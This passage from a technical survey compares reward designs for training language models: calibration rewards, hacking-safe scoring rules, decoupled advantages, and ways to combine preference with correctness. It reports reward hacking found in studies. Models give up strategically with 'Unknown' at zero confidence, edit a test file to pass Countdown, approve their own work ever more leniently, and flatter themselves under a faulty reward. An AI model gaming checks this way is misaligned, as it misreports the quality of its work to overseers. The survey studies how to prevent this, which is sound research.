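|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
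| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about three points. The classifier in the third row is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's work and estimates whether the answer is right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but generalized less well to other subjects.

The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 0.37, and its AUROC is 0.5. A model that claimed certainty about every answer would get the same figures. ECE also matches the error rate on each of the six other datasets. Even so, RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got many more answers right. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Damani et al.'s claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore true of the other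 datasets, but not of the task the model trained on.

The RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added a sentence asking for a number. To find out how much this lack of training mattered, they also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, as the RLCR model does. This lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

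The averages hide large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
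| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's calibration was much worse than RLVR's. The RLCR model was right 91% of the time, so it can't have been overconfident by more than nine points on average, and most of its calibration error must come from stating confidences that are too low. The RLVR model looks well calibrated only because it is always certain and the test is easy enough that it is usually right. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was still far too confident.

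A second set of models was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over three mathematics tests, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, while RLVR had an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26. On other subjects, RLCR was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than RLVR. On mathematics, the separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

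Damani et al. noticed that the mathematics model's analyses were generic, so they trained another version that first imitated 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that were more specific. Its AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

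### Which rewards are safe from hacking

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards prevent confidence reward hacking. They describe a reward by two functions: f(c) is what a right answer earns at confidence c, and g(c) is what a wrong answer earns. The expected reward is

p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

For honesty to pay best, the slope of this expression with respect to c must be zero at c = p. That gives p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0, which has to hold for every p. In terms of a single function h, the conditions are:

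- f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c = h(c) for every confidence c between 0 and 1;
- h(c) is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one;
- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition removes the incentive to give up. When confidence is honest, the expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does so at every confidence level, so becoming more accurate never lowers the expected reward. If h is always negative, reporting honest confidence is the only optimal policy.

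For RLCR, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so h is −2 everywhere. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, which only just meets the last condition. With the doubled penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails. A plain correctness reward meets all three conditions, but h = 0, so the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

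A developer can also build these rewards from the traditional penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) gives answering a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold t.

A model trained with a single threshold learns little about confidence, since it only has to determine whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani et al. trained a model with half a point for abstaining, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When they then told it to answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31.

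Suppose instead that the model states c once, and a program plays the game at every threshold, answering whenever t is below c. With a weight w(t) on each threshold, the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

The program answers at thresholds where it should have abstained if the model overstates its confidence, and misses points if the model understates it. Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward is safe from hacking, and that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. RLCR is the case w(t) = 2(1 − t), which puts more weight on low thresholds. Equal weight on all thresholds gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which they call the Brier-log hybrid.

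The weights determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence loses a model less reward. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses in the bridge example by claiming 0.9 or 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7. "Overconfidence-1000" is another of their safe rewards and puts most of its weight on low thresholds.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
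| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Reporting the honest figure maximizes all four rewards, although any other figure maximizes the first equally well. The differences between the rewards matter because training usually stops short of the optimum. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, models trained with rewards near the top of this range tended to be more overconfident than those trained with rewards near the bottom. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many of its outputs broke the required format.

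### Where hacking appeared

Tan and colleagues split their test questions by difficulty to see whether models exploit an unsafe reward in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified has two paragraphs removed at random, and the original HotpotQA has only hard questions.

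| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4, 75.5, 32.3 | 53.1, 39.4, 41.9 | 62.7, 42.5, 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness and log loss (unsafe) | 93.9, 69.8, 27.5 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 20.2, 6.2, 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier (unsafe) | 95.3, 75.2, 31.9 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 53.0, 23.2, 9.6 | 65.1 |
| RLCR (safe) | 95.3, 74.8, 31.2 | 51.1, 38.0, 39.8 | 63.2, 41.8, 20.3 | 65.0 |
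| Brier-log hybrid (safe) | 95.1, 74.6, 31.7 | 33.1, 22.6, 29.2 | 61.1, 40.0, 19.2 | 64.4 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model had learned to give up selectively, giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer could easily miss this if overall accuracy was still rising. The log loss did more damage, as the theory predicts, because it makes giving up worthwhile when the model's chance of being correct is below 65%, compared with 50% under the doubled penalty.

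On the original HotpotQA, neither unsafe reward did much harm. The questions are of the same kind, but the model has all the evidence and is right about two thirds of the time, so there are fewer questions where giving up has a higher expected reward than trying to answer. Damani et al. found something similar with a log-loss version of RLCR, which reached 59.5% on HotpotQA with no sign of hacking. But on an artificial task with little information, where the prompt allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence, the log-loss version gave that answer almost every time, while RLCR itself got 34.4% right.

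The BigMath result is harder to explain. The model got only about a third of BigMath's hard problems right, so the doubled penalty should have made giving up earn more reward than trying on many of them, yet accuracy stayed within half a point of the correctness-only model's. On DeepMath, where the correctness-only model was right 39–53% of the time, the same reward led to total collapse. Perhaps a model learns to give up only when doing so earns more reward across much of the training set. On BigMath, real attempts at the easier problems were still rewarded. Tan and colleagues leave when hacking occurs to future work.

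A smaller weight can make even the log loss safe in practice. With a weight of 0.19, giving up earns more reward than trying only if the chance of being right is below about 1.4%, and the model's accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on every dataset. Limiting the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the remaining incentive to give up, because a right answer would then never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence.

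A reward that is safe from hacking can still reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe the safe rewards' accuracies as largely similar to those of the correctness reward, but the Brier-log hybrid lost 20 points on easy DeepMath problems. This may be because it rewards attempts even less than RLCR does on questions the model rarely gets right. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.05 under the hybrid and 0.09 under RLCR. The best policy is still to try, since the reward is above zero, but noise in training can easily obscure such a weak incentive.

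### One output, two advantages

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training even when the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. They prove this for an overconfident model that is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Any update that makes right answers more common also raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high.

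The proof holds accuracy fixed when computing the direction that improves calibration, which weakens its conclusion. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 0.90, but the gap shrinks to 0.40. Gains in accuracy can therefore improve calibration even while raising the model's average confidence.

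A stronger reason to separate the two goals is that GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Suppose the model answers a question four times, with the results below. The last two columns show separate advantages for the solution and the confidence, without division by the standard deviation.

| Response | RLCR reward | Single advantage | Solution's own advantage | Confidence's own advantage |
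|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.865 | +0.5 | +0.315 |
| Right, 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.235 | +0.5 | −0.315 |
| Wrong, 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.165 | −0.5 | +0.385 |
| Wrong, 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.935 | −0.5 | −0.385 |

If the answer and the stated confidence share a single advantage, training reinforces a confidence of 0.2 after a right answer and discourages it after a wrong one. The Brier score alone would do the opposite. The effect averages out over many samples, as it does under a plain correctness reward, but it makes learning noisier.

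The last column uses a method from *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026), which divides each response into blocks and trains each block only on its own reward. A fair baseline for the confidence block is hard to find because the block follows a different solution in every response. The exact baseline is the average calibration reward after that same solution. Estimating it by sampling many confidence statements for each solution takes a lot of computation, so the method instead compares right answers with other right answers to the same question, and wrong answers with other wrong ones. On 100 mathematics problems, this came closer to the estimate from repeated sampling than comparing each response with the whole group did.

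Separate advantages also remove the incentive to hack the calibration reward, since the solution tokens never receive it. Damani et al. tested this with the Brier-only reward that had driven accuracy to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and confidence tokens, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

Ma and colleagues combine separate advantages with a less noisy target. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the solution an ordinary correctness reward. The confidence earns

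−| c − (λ · group accuracy + (1 − λ) · v) |,

where group accuracy is the share of the eight sampled answers to the question that were right. If five of eight are right and λ is 1, the target is 0.625 for all eight. That is much steadier than a target of 1 or 0, but it gives a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question the same confidence. A λ below 1 restores some of the difference.

This brings back part of the problem with absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model is right 70% of the time. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its average penalty is lowest when it always gives 0.85 as its confidence.

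DCPO did well despite this. The table gives accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. The mathematics figures for GRPO come from prompting the model to state its confidence.

| Test | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105 | 90.2%, 0.051 | 90.2%, 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 41.6%, 0.188 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3%, 0.593 | 24.1%, 0.134 | 28.3%, 0.130 |
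| Average of five mathematics tests | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0%, 0.393 | 26.7%, 0.231 | 31.4%, 0.223 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.8%, 0.386 | 24.8%, 0.290 | 28.3%, 0.267 |
| HumanEval+ | 94.4%, 0.083 | 93.1%, 0.036 | 94.7%, 0.034 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR trades accuracy for calibration. The programming results support this, since RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all three tests. The mathematics results are mixed. RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each, but more accurate on the other three tests. Merely asking the GRPO model for its confidence lowered its average accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, and most of DCPO's advantage over GRPO disappears if DCPO is compared with the higher figure.

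When they removed the separation from DCPO but kept the rest, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. But Pavlenko and colleagues report that their version of separate advantages performs about as well as RLCR in both accuracy and ECE on three Qwen2.5 models. The benefit of separation may therefore depend on the model or on how well the RLCR baseline was set up. Ma and colleagues found that their RLCR model stated mostly extreme confidences. Dividing by the standard deviation encourages such extremes. Damani et al. had removed that division, and their model used the full range of confidences.

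### A margin between right and wrong

RLCR can also be adjusted without separating the advantages. At confidence c, the reward for a right answer is 2c higher than for a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 at 0.1 and nothing at zero. A model that correctly reports low confidence on hard questions therefore receives little extra reward for solving them.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, address this overlap with a reward that keeps a gap of at least 1 between right and wrong answers. A right answer earns

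1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²),

and a wrong one earns −β₂c². The least confident right answer now earns 1, and the most humble wrong answer earns 0.

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this reward equals (1 + β)v − β(c − v)², which is RLCR with a larger correctness reward. They also tried RLCR with the Brier penalty cut to a third. With β = 0.5, the margin-based reward is 1.5 times that variant, so the two give the same advantages under standard GRPO. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is no longer proper. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, for example, a model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 54% confidence.

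Xuan and colleagues designed the reward for models that search for information before answering. Search seems to make overconfidence worse. On HotpotQA questions that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got wrong in every version of the test, its average confidence was 0.86 without search and 0.97 after reinforcement learning with search. On MATH-500 questions selected the same way, where the tool was a code interpreter, its average confidence was 0.97 without the tool and 0.89 after reinforcement learning with it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a failed program gives the model clear feedback, while a misleading web page looks much like a helpful one.

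Training search models with calibration rewards cut ECE by up to 68%, and the margin-based reward kept accuracy competitive with training on correctness alone. AUROC rose by up to 17%, so the models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The comparison with temperature scaling is less informative, because the temperature was fixed at 1.5 instead of being fitted to labelled examples.

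### When the model samples too few confidence values

Every reward in this section depends on the model trying different confidences. If a model states 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest, a group of eight responses contains no 0.3 92% of the time, and a group of 32 contains none 72% of the time. When every response in a group states the same confidence, there are no differences in confidence to reward, however good the scoring rule is. Wang and colleagues gave this explanation for why a Brier penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC.

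RLCR's results fit this explanation fairly well. On HotpotQA, training raised the AUROC of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 0.54 to 0.69. The AUROC of Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, and its ECE was still 0.23 after training. On other subjects, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the model can't have been entirely unable to improve.

The starting point may matter for the same reason. When Damani et al. trained only the analysis and confidence of a model already trained with RLVR, ECE fell to 0.08 but AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect that RLVR had left too little variety in the model's outputs. RLCR starts from the base model, before it has learned to express constant certainty. The 500 imitated analyses may have helped the mathematics model in a related way. They contained no confidence figures, but they gave the model specific doubts on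 which to base its own.

### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence leaves out the probabilities the model assigns to other answers. If the model assigns 70% to year A, a user may want to know whether the other 30% is all on year B or spread over a century.

One way to test whether a model's confidences are consistent is to sample several responses to the same question and add up the confidences for the different answers. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. Damani et al. found that the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets they tended to exceed 1, though by less than the RLVR model's, so the RLCR model still gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other. Even so, weighting each response's vote by its confidence produced the right answer more often than a simple majority vote.

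A reward can also ask for a list of answers directly. According to Tan and colleagues, whose own theory covers one answer at a time, Shuford and colleagues studied this in 1966, with a fixed bonus if the list includes the right answer. Combining such a bonus with the Brier score gives

R = 1 if the list contains the right answer, minus the sum of (cᵢ − vᵢ)² over the answers listed.

If the answers are all different and only one can be right, honest confidences earn the sum of the pᵢ². In the bridge example, "A, 70%; B, 30%" earns 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, compared with 0.49 for A alone. Listing a year that is certainly wrong at 0% adds nothing, and listing an answer with a 5% chance adds only 0.0025. Repeating A lowers the reward from 0.49 to 0.28, because the model gets the bonus once but the penalty twice.

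The verifier then has to detect when two answers are the same. If it counted "1931" and "the year 1931" as different answers and gave the bonus for each, a model could get more reward by rephrasing its best guess than by giving a genuinely different answer.

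## Combining human preference with correctness and calibration

A correctness reward and a calibration reward can be computed from the same answer key, so they are easy to compare. A preference reward comes from people's choices, so the developer has to decide how much preference reward a correct answer is worth. The usual options are to add the rewards together, count preference only when the answer passes the correctness check, require a minimum accuracy, or use different rewards for different prompts.

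### Sums and gates

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem. The verdict v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the preference score s lies between 0 and 1. A weighted sum sets the reward to v + ws, where w is the weight on preference. A gate sets it to v × s, so a wrong answer gets no reward however much people like it.

| Answer | v | s | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 2 | Gate |
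|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with no explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Right, clumsily explained | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, beautifully explained | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0 |

The gate selects the clumsy but correct answer. The sum also selects it at w = 1 but selects the wrong answer at w = 2, switching at w = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. If preference scores stay between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. Ordinary reward models produce unbounded scores, so no fixed weight guarantees this ordering.

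Gating also causes a problem with reward models, because their scores are fixed only up to an added constant. GRPO removes that constant from a sum when it subtracts the group's mean, but not from a gated reward. Adding 5 to every score in the table gives the right answers rewards of 5.1 and 5.4, so preference hardly matters. Subtracting 1 instead gives them −0.9 and −0.6, so the model earns more by being wrong. A developer therefore has to turn the score into a positive, bounded number before multiplying.

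A gated reward v × s, where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and s is the preference score, doesn't put correctness strictly first. Its average is the share of right answers times their average preference score. A style that is right 90% of the time, with right answers scoring 0.4 on average, gets 0.36, while one that is right 50% of the time, with right answers scoring 0.8, gets 0.40. Using v + v × s as the reward reverses the order, giving the first style 1.26 and the second 0.90.

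*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditioning the easier reward on the harder one, so that the easier reward counts only if the harder one reaches a threshold. The paper reports that giving the harder reward a larger weight often fails, because the model still earns the easier reward without it. The tests were on mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and for keeping to a length limit.

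A gate also provides no training signal when every answer in the group fails. As a compromise, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps the reward model's scores within limits set by the verifier. Wrong answers might earn between 0 and 0.2, for example, and right ones between 0.8 and 1. Preference then affects how right answers rank against each other, and likewise wrong ones, but a wrong answer can't score above a right one. On problems that are hard to verify, this method scored 56.5, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 for training with two model-based verifiers. Simply mixing the two rewards did poorly. *VeriGate* (2026) also found a gate more effective than a weighted sum, though it combined the verifier's verdict with scores for individual reasoning steps, not with human preference.

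### Constraints, routing and the Pareto front

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a target accuracy τ and maximise preference subject to it. The standard method maximises

E[s] + λ(accuracy − τ),

and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − accuracy)),

where η is a step size. If accuracy is below the target, λ rises and right answers earn more. A constraint is therefore a weighted sum that sets its own weight.

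Without a drift penalty, the best policy always gives the clumsy right answer if λ is above 0.55 and always gives the beautiful wrong one if λ is below 0.55. With a target of 80% correctness, the solution is λ = 0.55 and a policy that gives the right answer 80% of the time, for an average preference score of 0.51. This policy meets the target but gives a wrong answer one time in five, even though the model could be right every time. A developer who wants no avoidable errors needs a gate or a target of 100%.

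A policy is on the Pareto front if no other available policy does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Bhaskar and colleagues give a small example using routing, where the type of prompt determines the reward. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model, which had already learned to reason from examples, for 120 steps. Responses to chat prompts earned a preference reward and responses to mathematics prompts earned a correctness reward. The mixed run alternated between chat and mathematics batches. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are chat benchmarks judged by language models, and WildBench scores can be negative.

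| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The untrained model is not on the Pareto front, since the mixed run beats it on every measure. Among the other three, more chat training means better chat and worse mathematics. The mixed run scores only 0.7 points below the mathematics-only run on MATH-500, a difference of fewer than four problems. It scores 13 points below the chat-only run on AlpacaEval 2, but it had only about 60 steps of chat training instead of 120, so a longer run might close some of the gap.

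Routing gives each answer only one of the two rewards, so there is no need to decide how to weight them against each other. It also means that a clear explanation earns no credit on mathematics prompts, and that facts are not checked on chat prompts.

### When one reward drowns another

When two rewards are simply added, the one that varies most has the most influence. The reward model that Bhaskar and colleagues used has a standard deviation of about 13.6 points, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Adding the two without rescaling would give preference at least 27 times the spread of correctness. (Preference scores probably vary less among answers to a single prompt, which is the variation that matters in GRPO.) GRPO divides by the standard deviation only after the addition, so the division doesn't change the two rewards' relative influence. *Two is better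 than one* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with everything else held fixed. When it added the rewards before normalising, accuracy peaked early and drifted down, but when it normalised each reward separately, accuracy stayed at its peak.

GDPO (Liu et al.) does the same. It computes an advantage for each reward within the group, adds them, and rescales the totals across the whole batch. The example below uses four invented answers, only one of which is correct, and leaves out the rescaling.

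| Correct | Liked | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, the right answer that nobody likes gets the same advantage as the wrong answers that people like. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that any answers with equal totals get the same advantage. Normalising each reward before adding them favours the right answer in this group because fewer answers are right than liked.

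Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three totals are zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages.

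In experiments, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3% over GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and by up to 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It also kept more answers within the length limit. The rewards covered correctness, format, length and bugs. A learned preference score may behave differently, because normalisation enlarges small differences. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages become −1 and +1, although raters could hardly tell the answers apart.

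Dividing by the group's standard deviation suits calibration rewards less well because it can make a model overconfident about chance events, as happened in the forecasting experiments. Multiplying the calibration reward by a constant changes its influence without causing this overconfidence.

The right balance may also change during training. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use software tools, with equal weights on correctness and format. Correctness soon stopped improving while format was still changing, so *SAW* proposes weights that shift with the stage of training.

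### Human demonstrations as a second reward

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, which combines a verifier with a discriminator trained to estimate the probability D that a person, rather than the policy, produced an output. The policy's reward is v × D, where v is the verifier's score. The policy and the discriminator both keep training, so when the policy overuses a mannerism, the discriminator learns to recognise it.

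Demonstrations are not preferences. A demonstration records what somebody wrote, while a preference records which of two outputs somebody would choose. The two lead to different policies. For a feature that appears in a share h of human outputs and a share m of the policy's outputs, the best discriminator gives

D = h / (h + m).

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. An ominous story then gets a reward of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so the policy becomes less ominous. Once the shares match, every story gets 0.5 and the reward no longer favours either kind. If the reward were instead human preference, and readers slightly preferred ominous stories, weakly penalised training would make nearly all of the policy's stories ominous rather than stopping at 10%.

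Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- Bug fixing, with 22,000 human repairs to Python programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with a correctness reward alone, and the edits were about as small as human ones. The model trained only for correctness rewrote whole programs, although the prompt told it not to.
- Story writing, with 25,000 human stories. The share of stories that a judge preferred to a human's rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human ones, and 30% were overwritten.
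- An arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which the model can pass by editing the test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and VARL cheated about 1% of the time. Models trained on demonstrations and then for correctness cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a drift penalty.

The labels "verifier" and "human" don't fit every task. For stories, the "verifier" was a language model that chose between two texts, so it was a preference judge. The "human" demonstrations for Countdown came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them involved cheating.

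Countdown also gives the clearest comparison of a sum with a gate. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and cheating 0.02, and that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time while cheating always passes. Cheating then earns more than the average honest attempt under v + D (1.02 against 0.7), but less under v × D (0.02 against 0.1). In the experiment, the sum did much worse than the gate on Countdown. On bug fixing the choice made little difference, because small edits earned more from the discriminator under either formula.

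The verifier keeps the model from earning reward for wrong answers that look human, and the discriminator keeps it from earning reward for suspicious answers that pass the verifier. This protection depends on the demonstrations being mostly honest and on the discriminator using the right features. When the discriminator received whole stories instead of short descriptions of them, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable.

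### Reasoning trained on preference

Most reasoning models learn to reason from correctness rewards, and the skill doesn't carry over well to conversation. For example, a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters scored −10.2 on WildBench. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore kept the long reasoning but replaced the correctness reward with a preference reward, which a reward model assigns based only on the final reply. They trained their models on about 7,500 real user requests and compared each with a model that received the same reward but replied without reasoning first.

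The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat column averages three benchmarks, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

| Training | Chat | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 75.6 | 45.2 |
| Imitation of examples with reasoning | 19.4 | 72.3 | 40.6 |
| Preference reward, direct replies | 35.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
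| Preference reward, with reasoning | 44.0 | 57.1 | 45.2 |

Reasoning helped with chat, but both preference-trained models became worse at following precise instructions. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a reply obeys a rule about commas. Language models judged the chat benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from the judges and the reward model favoring the same kinds of reply. In a blind human comparison using a related model, the reasoning version beat the direct one on 31 of 50 prompts (62%), which could be due to chance.

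Reasoning may also help a model exploit a faulty reward. In one test, the researchers added half a standard deviation to the reward of any output containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's outputs and 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, it appeared in more than 90% of both models' outputs. With the normal reward, the direct model added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own reply or ended with a question to keep the user talking.

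### Checking work that has no answer key

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) treats instruction following as a correctness problem. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, and a second model checks whether the reply satisfies each item. The reward is the share of items satisfied. A reply that should have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel" earns 2/3 if it breaks one rule.

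Averaging a verifier's judgements over a list of requirements reduces noise. One verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, recognised only 47.7% of fully correct replies when it judged them whole, but 87.3% of satisfied requirements when it judged them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would still pass all five requirements of a perfect reply only 51% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from partial credit. Partial credit also rewards incomplete replies, though the user may have needed every requirement met.

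Cohere's Command R7B was trained on 56,339 prompts whose requirements a program could check, so the learned reward could be compared with an exact one.

| Reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9 |
| Checklist, GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | 84.2 |
| Checklist, GPT-OSS-120B as verifier | 85.0 |
| Whole reply, GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | 80.8 |
| Whole reply, GPT-OSS-120B as verifier | 85.6 |
| Exact rules | 88.9 |

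The checklist clearly helped the weaker verifier but not the stronger one. The quality of the checklist also mattered. In shorter runs with the 20B verifier, checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 led to a score of 82.4, checklists written by the untrained policy to 75.1, and the true list of requirements to 85.9.

Soft-SVeRL is the version in which the policy verifies its own work, so it can raise its reward by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, it drifted towards approving everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps. Dash and colleagues added training on labelled verdicts, a penalty for approving items in failed replies, and several votes per item. With these safeguards, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps, a much smaller gain than with an external verifier.

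*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a preference reward, although it too claims to bring verifiable rewards to a task without exact answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues trained a judge on human choices between pieces of mostly Chinese writing. The judge states some principles, criticises two texts and scores each from 0 to 10. A program can verify whether the judge agreed with the human choice, and this check is used to train the judge. The writing model then produces a group of texts, and one is picked at random as the reference. Each text earns +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise.

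The judge agreed with human choices on 57.5% of creative texts and 54.8% of everyday ones, while an ordinary reward model trained on far more data agreed on 64.7% and 62.8%. But the policy trained on the ordinary model began to produce gibberish and added an average of 417 units of text justifying its own work, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero. The policy that produced gibberish still got the highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark. Accuracy on existing pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model works once a policy is trained against it.

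Human evaluators compared Writing-R1, a version that started from a model already trained on examples, with that starting model. They preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the starting model 13 times, with 106 ties. They also preferred Writing-R1 to the same starting model trained with the ordinary reward model, but the result was 28 to 18 with 120 ties, which is too close to settle which reward is better.

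### How developers order the rewards

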